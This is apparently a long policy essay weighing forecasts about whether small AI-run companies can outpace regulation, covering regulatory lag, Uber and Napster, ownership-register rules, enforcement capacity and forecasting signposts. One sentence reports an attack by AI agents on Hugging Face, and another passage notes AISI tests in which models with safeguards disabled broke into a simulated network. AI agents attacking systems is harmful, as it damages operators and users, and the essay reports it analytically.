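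New York's RAISE Act, which Mondaq reports will take effect on 1 January 2027, covers the developers of the most advanced models. It would affect a dozen founders who rent a model only if it changed what the developer let them do. Illinois's ban on AI therapy would affect them directly if they offered therapy there. The ban took effect as soon as the governor signed it in August 2025, but the state gave employers about 17 months to prepare for its rules on AI in hiring. Violating the therapy ban carries a fine of up to $10,000 per violation.

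The robocall case shows how quickly a regulator can act when an existing law fits. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters got calls from an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice urging them not to vote. On 8 February, 18 days later, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) announced that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law, so callers generally need a person's consent to use them. Cheap voice cloning had by then been available for about a year. The FCC also had a company it could punish, Lingo Telecom, which had carried the calls and agreed that August to pay $1 million.

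A government may quickly threaten a restriction but never impose it. Within a week of Kimi K3's release in July 2026, the White House suggested it might bar American companies from using Chinese models, according to @IT's Japanese article *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. The industry objected, and 235 companies soon signed a letter against restricting open models. By mid-September, the US government was still only considering a ban.

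Platforms can change their rules faster than legislatures can, but they also struggle to enforce them. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, banned ChatGPT's answers within five days of the chatbot's release. Six months later, many of its volunteer moderators went on strike because the company had told them to stop removing most answers that merely looked AI-written.

Banks act quickly against individual customers but change shared systems slowly. A bank can close a suspicious account within days or weeks, without waiting for a new law. But American card companies waited until October 2015 to make shops without chip-card readers liable for some fraud, almost ten years after British shops switched to chip cards.

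A platform can ban a group only from its own service, so a small group will often face bans from several platforms before a law stops it across a whole market. Institutions have sometimes taken far longer to respond than in any case in the table, as with bank secrecy, which lasted for decades.

### Preparing before the window opens

Scholars have studied the delay between technology and law for at least a century. The sociologist William Ogburn called it "cultural lag" in 1922. One of his examples was factory accidents, which became common in the United States after about 1870, but states did not begin to pass lasting workers' compensation laws until around 1910. *Regulating Business Innovation as Policy Disruption* (Biber, Light and colleagues, 2017) follows similar conflicts from the Model T to Airbnb.

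David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why officials often act late. At first they can easily change how people use a technology, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, people and businesses depend on it, and change has become expensive. A small group that wants to keep its gains would like to reach that stage before officials understand what it is doing.

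Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, wants governments to use the time before a dangerous capability spreads. She argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that states can't keep such a capability away from people indefinitely without very intrusive controls, because any given level of performance soon becomes cheap to match. What she calls the "adaptation buffer" runs from a capability's first appearance, or a clear forecast of it, until it is widely available. During that time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do.

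Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer, and both would shorten the group's window. Developers can delay the release of open models, which raises A. Researchers can forecast a dangerous ability earlier, which lets officials start work sooner and lowers R. In the invented example, delaying release by six months and starting work six months earlier would give A = 10 and R = 24. The window would shrink from 26 months to 14, too short for a group that needs 18.

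*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes what a society can do with that time. It defines adaptation as reducing the harm from AI without changing which AI abilities exist or who has them. Adaptation can take three forms: avoidance makes harmful use harder or more expensive, defence stops the use from succeeding, and remedy limits the damage afterwards. If a clinic advertises invented doctors, for example, an advertising platform could check medical licences (avoidance), patients could look the doctors up in official registers (defence), and a court could order refunds (remedy).

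Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle of identifying a risk, choosing a response, then carrying it out and measuring whether it works. Delays can occur at any stage, and knowing about a harm doesn't ensure a response to it. Smoking, for example, remained common for decades after its dangers were widely understood.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into a well-protected simulated company network in every completed run. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had no human defenders. When AISI published the results in December 2026, the National Cyber Security Centre told British organizations to review their risk assessments. One of the two models, GPT-6 Astra, had come out in September, so if open models lag six or seven months behind, they would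 have similar skill by about April 2027.

Defenders may not have enough time to respond. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* includes the argument that a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. After a wave of serious software flaws in October 2026, Lambert's *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) cited a report that emergency responders were under strain, though he took their extra work as a sign that the system was functioning. Toner accepts that defenders might run out of time, especially if several new threats arrive at once or someone finds a way to make existing models much better at hacking.

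Adaptation buffers also matter much less for a group that does nothing obviously dangerous. Security agencies prepare for hackers and terrorists, but probably nobody is preparing for a dozen people who run forty clinics well. Such a group can rent the newest model immediately and may face no organized response until a competitor or patient complains.

### Uber and Napster

Uber grew until many governments changed their rules in its favour. It began offering rides in San Francisco in 2010, and that October regulators ordered it to stop operating without a licence. It kept operating, and in September 2013 California became the first state to create a new legal category for companies like it. Most other states later passed laws of their own.

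*Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Pollman and Barry, 2017) uses Uber as an example of a company whose business plan depends on changing the law. Such companies operate in legal grey areas, try to grow "too big to ban", and ask their users for political support. In 2016 Uber and Lyft left Austin, Texas, after voters upheld a rule requiring fingerprint checks for drivers. Both returned the next year, after the state legislature overrode the city's rule. *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption* (Collier, Dubal and Carter) describes how Uber first disregarded taxi rules and then obtained separate rules for itself.

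Shawn Fanning was 18 when he launched Napster, a music-sharing service, in June 1999. It had about 26 million users at its peak. Record companies sued in December 1999, and despite its popularity Napster lost in court and shut down in July 2001. It had run for about 25 months, longer than the 18 months that the group in the example needs, so a longer window alone would probably not have saved it.

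Napster was in a weaker position than Uber. Copyright law was national and clearly prohibited much of what Napster's users did, while taxi rules were local and often didn't mention ride-hailing apps. A few rich record companies could sue together, whereas taxi companies were scattered across many cities. Napster also ran central servers that listed who had which songs, so a judge could stop the service by giving orders to one company. Its users didn't defend it for long, because they could easily move to other file-sharing services.

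Size also helped Uber, which was no longer a small group by the time California changed its rules. It had raised about $258 million the month before and could pay for lawyers, lobbyists and cheap rides. Pollman and Barry expect well-funded and well-connected companies to be best placed to use this strategy. YouTube was still small when it faced similar copyright problems, but it sold itself to Google for $1.65 billion in 2006, about 20 months after its founding. When the media company Viacom sued for more than $1 billion the next year, Google could pay for the defence.

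Even Uber's gains were not entirely secure. In 2015 it campaigned successfully against a limit on its growth in New York City, but in 2018 the city stopped issuing most new for-hire vehicle licences. This held Uber back, but it also made it harder for new companies to follow it. A late response can therefore protect early entrants from later competitors.

Founders can also keep their money after a business loses permission to operate, as Medvi's founder might if regulators closed his company. To keep the business too, he would need to make closing it politically difficult. AI might let a dozen founders serve as many customers as Uber did in 2013 without a large staff, but Uber could also call on thousands of drivers for political support because they earned money from it. If regulators closed a clinic chain run mostly by AI, half a million patients might miss it, but hardly any employees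 would lose their jobs.

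## Whether governments have the will and the means to tighten

A small group can keep its gains for good if no government wants to take them away, or if the governments that want to can't. When the US Treasury announced in August 2026 that it would delete records of who owns American companies, it had a working database and about 15 million reports, so it had the means to check owners but no longer wanted to. Other governments pass strict rules but lack the staff to enforce them. The second forecast will come true only if governments have both the will and the means.

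### Who asks for tighter gates

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation because the state can keep competitors out. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had allowed no new major American airline since its creation in 1938. Each incumbent gains a great deal from such barriers, while millions of customers each lose too little to organize against them.

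American banks, for example, supported a national register of company owners, partly because they already had to collect owners' names from their business customers. Police and prosecutors want such registers for investigations. Fraud victims also have good reason to support the registers, but they seldom have an organization to lobby on their behalf.

Small-business groups, privacy advocates and technology companies resist tighter rules. Crypto firms have become especially powerful opponents. Fairshake, the industry's main political fund, spent about $130 million on the 2024 American elections, and the exchange Coinbase paid for the six users' lawsuit over Tornado Cash. Stigler's theory therefore also explains resistance to regulation, because an industry that has grown rich from a gap can pay to keep it open, and a small group that uses the same gap benefits without contributing.

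### How the United States reversed its ownership law

Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021 as part of a defence bill, overriding President Trump's veto of the bill. The act required companies to tell the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) who really owned them. CBS News' *Musk said he'd "look into" a corporate disclosure law* reports that the act had support from both parties and covered nearly 33 million companies when reporting began in 2024.

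The act targeted small companies. It exempted any company with more than 20 full-time US employees, over $5 million in annual sales and a US office. Medvi, with two employees, would not have qualified for the exemption. A small group that replaced its staff with AI would have had to report its owners however large its business became.

In March 2025 a conservative comedian asked Elon Musk on X to get the Corporate Transparency Act's reporting rule scrapped, and Musk replied that he could look into it. The next day the Treasury said it would stop enforcing the act against American companies and citizens. It did not tell CBS News whether Musk had contacted it, so his influence is unproven. An interim rule later that month exempted American companies. According to Mondaq's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality Of Corporate Transparency Act*, only a few thousand foreign businesses still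 had to report after that, and they could leave out their American owners.

The Treasury made the exemption permanent in August 2026. In the department's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), Secretary Scott Bessent called the reporting duty burdensome for millions of law-abiding owners. Opponents of the duty cite FinCEN's own estimate of the burden. *Attorney General McCuskey leads multistate coalition to protect small businesses*, from the West Virginia Attorney General's Office, gives that estimate as more than 150 million hours and nearly $30 billion in the first two years. Spread across 32.6 million companies, that is about four and a half hours and $920 each.

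Prosecutors in Minnesota and Arizona have sued to restore the reports and stop the deletion. They argue that investigators can't know in advance which companies will matter, and that without the register they must send legal demands to one bank after another. On 27 October, 20 states and the District of Columbia filed a similar suit. National Law Review's *States Challenge FinCEN’s Corporate Transparency Act Exemptions* says FinCEN plans to finish deleting the data by February 2027. American companies remain exempt for now, though Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* notes their reporting duties could return if the states win.

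The act is still law. The National Small Business Association asked the Supreme Court to strike it down so that no later administration could revive it (Pinner, 2026, *Corp. Transparency Law Unconstitutional, Justices Told*). The court declined in October to hear the case. A future Treasury could therefore bring the duty back with a new rule, but if the deletion goes ahead, it would have to start with an empty database.

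This history is some evidence against the second forecast. Supporters of the act needed two-thirds of both houses to override a veto, and the Treasury undid most of the act without a vote in Congress. Banks, though powerful incumbents, didn't get what they wanted.

### Britain's checks on directors

Britain has moved the other way. Since 18 November 2025, nobody there can set up a company until its directors have verified their identities with Companies House, which runs the public register. Existing directors and people who own or control companies had a year to comply. They can verify for free online or pay an authorized provider, such as an accountant.

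Many people waited until close to the deadline to verify their identities. Official figures in Geary's *Millions of directors still unverified* (2026) show that 55% of directors and 42% of people with significant control had reported a verified identity at the end of June 2026. By 11 November, 88.1% of companies had met the requirements, and Companies House had verified 12.18 million appointments, 85.55% of those due, according to ABC Money's *About 90% of live companies complete Companies House identity checks* (2026).

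Penalties so far have been light. Courts convicted 131 defendants of failing to file a yearly statement, with an unverified identity as an aggravating factor, and imposed fines that averaged about £250. The Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026) describes the first three convictions of directors for failing to verify their identities, with fines of £80 to £307. Brodies' *First Prosecutions For Failure To Complete ID Verification* (2026) adds that an unverified director's acts for the company remain valid, and that nobody had yet publicized a case against a person with significant control.

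An £80 fine won't deter a serious fraudster, so the check on new companies probably matters more. Companies House says better detection prevented over 2,700 suspicious incorporations between April and October. But the compliance figures show only that named people proved who they were, and a nominee for a hidden owner can pass the same check with a genuine passport.

### Mixed signals in autumn 2026

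On 29 September 2026, Trump and six large technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors for advanced AI. The companies joined voluntarily, and no court can enforce the accord. The Associated Press headlined a 2026 article *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI*.

His administration has also tried to stop states from regulating AI. In December 2025 an executive order told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, although the Senate had voted 99 to 1 that July against a ten-year ban on such laws. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a Utah AI safety bill died after the White House wrote to oppose it. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the bill, then beat a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote, and he plans to bring the bill back.

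Some other states have tightened their AI laws, and others have loosened them. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law after the Computer & Communications Industry Association asked him to veto it. Colorado replaced its 2024 law with a weaker one based on giving people notice, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

The November elections strengthened supporters of more rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress, and that more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Later that month, a sponsor of the main House bill on AI developers announced a change that would let stricter state laws remain in force. But the Democrats have 56 senators, and overriding a veto takes 67 Senate votes.

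These disputes matter more as evidence of what politicians want than for their effect on a dozen founders. The Utah and House bills both cover companies that train the largest models, not those that rent them. But Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, argues that differing state rules cost smaller businesses the most, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Cheap AI legal work should weaken that argument over time.

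### Rules without enforcement

FATF rates each country's laws against money laundering separately from how well they work. In a 2022 review it found that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws overall, up from 36% in 2012. For company ownership, 52% of the countries it had assessed had the necessary laws, but only 9% were using them effectively.

FATF gave the United States (in 2016) and China (in 2019) its lowest rating for preventing the misuse of companies. Britain got the second-highest rating in 2018, even though its company register still accepted owners' names without checking them. The ratings are therefore a rough guide at best, but the gap between laws and results is too large for the rating method to explain.

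Staffing explains part of the gap. FinCEN received about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in the 2023 fiscal year and had roughly 300 employees, or about one for every 15,000 reports. Investigators mostly search the reports for names they already suspect. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which collects federal taxes, lost about 26% of its staff in the first months of 2025, according to the National Taxpayer Advocate, an independent office within the IRS.

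A government can also reduce an agency's capacity on purpose. In December 2025 a group of states sued because the acting director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which supervises lenders, was refusing to request its funding. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Attorney General Rayfield Sues Trump Administration to Defend Critical Consumer Protection Efforts* (2025) said the bureau would almost certainly run out of money in January. Small lenders have less to fear from a regulator when its head doesn't want it to act.

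### What AI adds to enforcement

AI could make up for some of the missing staff. The US Treasury said machine learning helped it recover $1 billion from cheque fraud in the 2024 fiscal year. The figure doesn't show how much staff would have recovered without the software.

In a French trial, tax officials in nine départements used software to find swimming pools in aerial photographs and compared them with property records. They found more than 20,000 undeclared pools, worth about €10 million in tax. An early version of the software was wrong about 30% of the time and sometimes mistook solar panels for pools, so officials had to check its results.

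Marco Battaglini, Luigi Guiso and colleagues (2022) used past audits to train an algorithm to predict where inspectors would find evasion in the tax returns of Italians who run businesses alone. They estimated that replacing the least productive tenth of audits with the algorithm's choices would have raised detected evasion by as much as 38% with no extra inspectors. Auditing a very small business usually costs more than it brings in, but better selection could make many of these audits worthwhile.

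The gains against money laundering look smaller. In Project Hertha (2025), the Bank for International Settlements and the Bank of England tested AI on simulated payments between 1.8 million accounts. Banks found 12% more illicit accounts when they could also use an analysis of the whole payment system.

Even a good detector produces many false alarms when crime is rare. Suppose 10,000 of a million companies launder money, and a system flags 90% of them along with 5% of the honest ones. It would flag 9,000 launderers and 49,500 honest companies, so only about 15% of its flags would be right, and somebody would still have to look into all 58,500. These tools also need records to search, and FinCEN's deletion would leave them with fewer.

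### The United States, the EU and China

| | Must companies report their owners? | Main source of leverage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Only foreign companies, and not their American owners | Control over dollar payments | A new administration can reverse the rules |
| European Union | Yes, to national registers | Access to a market of about 450 million people | National authorities enforce the rules unevenly |
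| China | Yes, since November 2024, though many small firms can claim an exemption | Real-name rules for phones and online accounts | Local enforcement and informal channels for money |

The EU is building capacity slowly, but its course is harder to reverse because one government can't repeal EU law alone. A single set of anti-money-laundering rules will apply across the bloc from July 2027, and it will ban anonymous crypto accounts at companies that hold customers' coins. The EU's new anti-money-laundering authority in Frankfurt will start directly supervising about 40 financial groups in 2028.

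China comes closest to having both the will and the capacity, but people evade even its bans. After it outlawed Bitcoin mining in 2021, its measured share of the world's mining fell to zero. Within months it was back to about a fifth, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, apparently because miners had kept operating in secret.

### What a disaster would change

Believers in the second forecast can reply that today's politics is a poor guide, because one visible disaster could quickly create the will to tighten controls. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The act required banks to verify the identity of new customers, a rule that later governments have kept. The AI agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 caused alarm, but by the end of September the White House had produced only a voluntary accord. Deaths, or losses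 that ordinary voters felt, would probably produce a stronger response.

A law passed in alarm may do the most harm to people who had nothing to do with the disaster. In 2007 the toymaker Mattel recalled millions of toys, many because of lead paint. Congress responded in 2008 with a law that required outside laboratories to test children's products. Small makers of wooden toys complained that the tests could cost more than they earned, while Mattel got permission to use its own laboratories. Congress did not relax the rules for very small makers until 2011, which was too late for some of them.

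If an anonymous group used AI to cause a disaster, banks and platforms might similarly demand years of records, which twelve honest founders would lack. The forecast of tightening would then be correct, but much of the effect would be to protect incumbents, as Stigler would expect.

### The civil-liberties objection

Critics of tight gates also worry about what governments will do with the information. One of the Oregon plaintiffs who challenged the Corporate Transparency Act feared that officials could use ownership data as "a potential cudgel against political speech", according to East Oregonian's *Oregonians file fifth suit against federal financial reporting law*. CPA Practice Advisor's *Judge Refuses to Block Enforcement of New Corporate Transparency Act* reports fears of federal action against cannabis businesses that Oregon law permits, and of the deportation of immigrants who own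 companies.

American judges have mostly rejected the constitutional version of this argument. A federal appeals court held that a uniform and limited duty to report owners is not, on its face, an unreasonable search. The EU's top court, however, ruled in 2022 that opening ownership registers to the general public interfered too much with owners' privacy. EU authorities kept their access, and Britain's register remains public.

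Legal limits don't protect people from mistakes, and automated enforcement can spread mistakes quickly. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of childcare-benefit fraud, partly by using a risk-scoring algorithm. It demanded large repayments that ruined some families, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. As AI gets better at choosing whom to investigate, a faulty rule can affect more people before anyone notices.

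Dean Ball, who works on concentration of power at OpenAI, proposes a narrower kind of check called "bounded legibility" in *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball 2026), a post that gives his own views. Under his proposal, when an AI system takes a high-stakes action that affects bystanders' safety or property, someone must be able to trace it to a responsible person or organization. People could use AI anonymously in many other settings. He also wants law to help small organizations where it can, instead of centralizing power.

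Under this proposal, the clinic founders' agents would have to be traceable when they ordered drugs, but a founder who used AI to write a political pamphlet could stay anonymous. This resolves much of the objection for plainly dangerous actions. Lending is harder to classify, because the borrower has agreed to the loan and isn't a bystander, but a dishonest lender can ruin thousands of borrowers.

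## Signs that would show which forecast is right

The evidence so far doesn't settle which of the three forecasts is right, so it helps to decide in advance what evidence would. A signpost is an observation that is more likely under one forecast than another. To be useful, it must also be measurable and appear early enough for people to act on it. For example, if every small clinic chain in America had closed by 2040, that would be good evidence that states and incumbents had tightened their checks, but it would come too late to help anyone decide whether to start one.

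Fast adoption of AI can't show which forecast is right, though people often cite it, because all three forecasts predict it. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* estimates that a tenth of Americans were using ChatGPT every week less than two years after its release, which is faster than almost any earlier technology spread.

### How much a sign should change a belief

Suppose Ana, one of the clinic founders, thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will remove the constraints. She then sees a sign that had a 60% chance of appearing if that forecast is right and a 20% chance if it is wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, gives her new estimate:

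(0.3 × 0.6) ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.18 ÷ 0.32 ≈ 56%

These numbers are invented. If the sign doesn't appear when it should, the formula uses the chances of its absence, 40% and 80%, and Ana's estimate falls to about 18%. She therefore has to keep track of signs that didn't appear, which newspapers rarely report.

A second sign of the same strength would raise her estimate from 56% to 79%, but only if the two signs don't share a cause. Exame's *Startups de uma pessoa só* (2026) reports that about 36% of the startups created in 2025 on Carta, a platform for managing company shares, had a single founder, up from 31% a year earlier. It also reports that solo founders created 63% of new companies on Stripe's registration service in the second quarter of 2026. Both figures probably reflect the same trend, so the second should change her estimate very little.

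A billion-dollar company with two employees is weak evidence for the first forecast if it rents its licences, as Medvi does. Such a company could appear under any of the forecasts, because regulators can still act against its suppliers and large rivals can still use the same AI. Instagram also reached a billion-dollar price with a tiny staff before AI agents existed. If Ana gives a company like Medvi a 90% chance of appearing under the first forecast and a 70% chance otherwise, seeing one raises her estimate that the first forecast is right from 30% to only 36%. If the same company held its own licences, the chances might be 30% and 5%, and her estimate would rise to 72%.

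### Ten signposts

The thresholds in the last three columns of the table are rough judgements, not published standards, about what each measure would have to show by the end of 2029. The measure for capital is solo founders' share of investment divided by their share of startups. According to Exame, solo founders started about 30% of Carta's 2024 startups but received 14.7% of the money raised in rounds with a set share price, a ratio of about 0.5.

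| Measure | Who publishes it | Recent reading | AI removes the limits | States and incumbents tighten | Large organizations gain as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical work: a humanoid's output as a share of a person's | Makers such as UBTech | 30% to 50%, in some factory tasks | 80% at sites nobody prepared | 80%, but only behind barriers | 80%, but mostly in large firms' fleets |
| Capital: solo founders' share of investment ÷ share of startups | Carta | About 0.5 for 2024 | Above 0.9 | Below 0.3, as investors ask for more proof | 0.4 to 0.6 |
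| Identity: synthetic fraud as a share of applications | SentiLink | 0.58% in late 2025, then lower | Above 1.5% for two years | Below 0.3% after new checks | 0.5% to 0.9% |
| Reputation: link between past ratings and replies to job bids | Cui and colleagues, once | 22% stronger after April 2023 | Weaker than before April 2023 | Stronger, and platforms verify past work | Stronger, without new checks |
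| Agent checks: laws on liability for autonomous agents | *AI Identity*, once | None in April 2026 | Still none | In force across the EU or in 20 US states | Rules that allow a set number of agents per employee |
| Havens: active companies in Próspera | Próspera | More than 500 | 5,000, with bank accounts abroad | Honduras closes the zone | 5,000, mostly owned by large firms |
| Relative strength: share of US retail sales going to firms with under 100 employees | US Census Bureau | About a quarter in 2017 | Above 35% | Below 20%, with more licence refusals | 20% to 25% |
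| Access to AI: lag of the best open-weight model | Raschka, Epoch AI and AISI | About 4 months on average from January to May 2026 | Under 6 months | Over 12 months, because of legal limits | Over 12 months, because developers favour selected customers |
| Response lag: median time from a new tool to an official rule | Nobody regularly | 37 months for five rules since ChatGPT | Over 36 months | Under 18 months | No clear prediction |
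| Enforcement: countries that use company-ownership laws effectively | FATF | 9% in 2022 | Under 15% | Over 40% | No clear prediction |

If none of these readings changed before the end of 2029, those for agent checks, access to AI, response lag and enforcement would favour the first forecast, and those for capital, identity, reputation and relative strength would favour the third. None would favour the second, but that is partly because tightening, which would support it, is a change. The capital reading is weaker evidence than it looks, since solo founders may need less money.

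Robot productivity is hard to measure, but counting robots would be a poor substitute. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites the International Federation of Robotics' figure of 4.664 million industrial robots in use in 2024, 9% more than a year earlier, but warns against treating them all as autonomous AI systems. Most are conventional machines that a small clinic couldn't use.

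The relative strength of small groups and large companies is hard to judge early because the Census Bureau runs its economic census only every five years. More frequent figures tend to cover only one of the two. Sina Finance's *AI助力“一人公司”崛起* (2026), a Chinese article, reports Stripe's finding that the number of solo operators on its platform with over $1 million in yearly revenue doubled between 2023 and 2025, while the number with over $10 million nearly tripled. These operators can do more than before, but they have not gained on larger companies if those companies' sales grew just as fast.

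*How Organizations Use AI* (2026) found that the top 5% of American public firms by revenue in each industry were 11.3 percentage points more likely than the rest to adopt ChatGPT Enterprise. But larger adopters used it less per employee, and the data don't cover small private firms. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found no large fall in headcount so far. In the technology sector, the firms that used AI most deeply had more employees than the others.

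### Whether a small group can keep what it builds

None of the ten measures directly tests whether a small group can keep a large project going against opposition, which takes years to observe. Suppose a company has a 5% chance of being forced out of business each year if AI has removed the constraints and a 20% chance if it hasn't. Ana's estimate that AI has removed them would rise from 30% to 34% if the company survived one year, and to 50% if it survived five.

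The best evidence would be a company of a few dozen people that holds its own licences and keeps sales above $100 million for five years. During that time, a large competitor would also need to have sued it, undercut its prices or pressed its suppliers to drop it. Otherwise, its survival might show only that nobody had tried to stop it. Medvi can't pass this test before September 2029, when it turns five, and it would first have to get its own licences. Base44 can't pass because Wix owns it.

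Licences would give an earlier sign. A state health department would know within a year or two whether it was licensing groups of a dozen people to run several clinics each. After the first renewals, it would also know whether those groups had kept their licences.

A small group winning a dispute with a state would also be strong evidence, if the group paid for its own case and the state then let it keep operating. Coinbase funded the Tornado Cash users who defeated the US Treasury. Próspera's developer may win its arbitration too, but it started with far more money than a small group has.

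### What forecasters expect

Most published forecasts on these questions concern what AI can do or how many people a company employs. In November 2025, 60 forecasters on the forecasting website Metaculus put the chance that a company with one employee would reach a $1 billion valuation before 2030 at 6% (*Will a company with 1 employee achieve a $1 billion valuation*, 2025). Amodei had given 70 to 80% for 2026 alone.

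The terms of such questions can matter as much as the odds. *Will there be a billion-dollar company with only one person by 2040*, a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold, requires a company listed in New York and operated by only one person. It stood at 37% in April 2025. Another Manifold question, *What will be the first one-person company to reach a $1 billion*, excludes companies that use contractors in place of employees, which would probably rule out a company built like Medvi even if Gallagher's brother left.

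Forecasters expect cheap robots much sooner than robots that can safely handle people. Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning* is about a robot that learns new tasks from video and costs under $20,000. In July 2026, 112 forecasters gave a 74% chance of such a robot before 2030. Metaculus' *When will there be a robot available for sale* (2024) is about a robot that can safely change a baby's diaper without help. In October 2025, its 18 forecasters expected one in July 2041, while the forecast for a reliable household robot, on a related question, was August 2032. Drawing blood also means touching someone who may move, so the diaper question is more relevant to a clinic.

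On capital, Metaculus' *Will AI successfully act on the instruction, “Go make $1 million”* (2024) forecasts whether an AI will turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. In October 2024, its 57 forecasters gave this a 16.3% chance of happening before 2030. Most of today's agents didn't exist then, so the figure needs updating.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047.

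To qualify, an AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person. Such a system would make intellectual work far easier to get done, but its arrival wouldn't show which of the three forecasts was right, because it could exist under any of them.

The panel may also be too cautious. Its median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks 80% of the time, but METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. The medians also leave out a lot of disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that differences between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts.

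These surveys are easy to misunderstand. The Forecasting Research Institute reported a 23% probability of rapid progress by 2030, but the experts had predicted what share of the panel would say that progress had been rapid. A discussion of the institute's *Introducing LEAP* led it to correct the result.

Fewer forecasts cover the need for permission. Metaculus' *AI Diffusion Community* includes a question on whether, before 2030, any regulator will ban the deployment of AI agents in a country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A ban would support the second forecast, though it would restrict large firms too. Self-driving cars may provide an earlier test of whether the need for permission outlasts a technical problem. The superforecaster in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* expects these cars to spread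 almost everywhere eventually, but says dealing with rules city by city will slow them down.

Past accuracy gives some reason to trust such forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 169 people's 2022 forecasts on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well.

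Metaculus publishes Brier scores, which average the squared gap between each forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Perfect forecasts score 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. According to the discussion of *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, the site scored 0.126 up to March 2023 across the whole life of its questions, and 0.092 when only the final forecasts counted. Resolved questions tend to cover shorter periods than those that run to 2030 or 2040, so these scores probably make long-range forecasts look more reliable than they are.

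### Measures that someone could start collecting

Some of the most useful measures don't seem to be public. Stripe could follow every solo operator that passed $1 million in 2023, including those that later closed or hired staff, and publish how many still earn that much in 2028. The Census Bureau could ask companies how much of their revenue depends on one platform or on someone else's licence. Under30CEO's *Solo Business Applications Climb as AI Fills the First Hire* describes Alex Willen, who runs about a dozen online brands without staff and expects sales of $2.5 million to $3 million this year. He gets about 80% of his revenue through Amazon.

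Counts of companies that use AI don't show how much work those companies hand over to agents. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) argues that measuring this would require data on delegation and audits. AI developers and their business customers have many of the necessary logs and could publish totals without revealing what any one company does.

University researchers could repeat the shell-company experiment every two years with AI-written applications for bank accounts and business licences. If they assigned applications at random, they could see whether better AI gets more false applicants through, and whether banks then respond. They would need regulators' permission and would have to stop before opening any accounts. A public laboratory such as NIST could time robots and people at the same tasks in buildings the robots' manufacturers had never seen.

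The Federal Reserve could ask lenders to report confirmed losses from synthetic identities under one definition. The resulting total would still leave out fake identities that lenders hadn't recognized, but it would replace estimates that differ almost 200-fold.

### Signs that are easy to misread

Reports about solo companies often leave out how long the founder stays solo or who else does the work. Founder Institute, a startup programme, calls a product "built largely by one person" the first real solo unicorn (a unicorn is a private company worth at least $1 billion). It concedes that the label is disputable because the product reached that value through an acquisition. The median solo founder on Carta makes a first hire after 399 days, according to Exame. An accurate article about a company without employees can therefore be out of date a year later.

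Business registrations have a similar problem. Under30CEO reports research by the economist Liya Palagashvili, who counted new filings with no early sign of hiring. Over two years, these filings rose 26.8% in sectors where AI can do much of the work, but fell 0.4% in wholesale and construction. The comparison makes AI a more plausible cause, but the research is preliminary. Many registered businesses also never earn much. The payroll company Gusto found that small companies that adopted AI increased their headcount about 7% more than similar companies that didn't.

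Companies that sell identity checks benefit when fraud looks worse, so their fraud totals deserve less weight than a rate they have measured the same way for years. SentiLink sells checks too, but it gains little from making synthetic fraud look rarer, except perhaps to show that its checks work.

A robot video is weak evidence unless the maker says how many attempts it took, whether a person steered the robot remotely, and whether the robot had practised in that room. Physical Intelligence's robot, for example, needed coaching from a person to load an air fryer.

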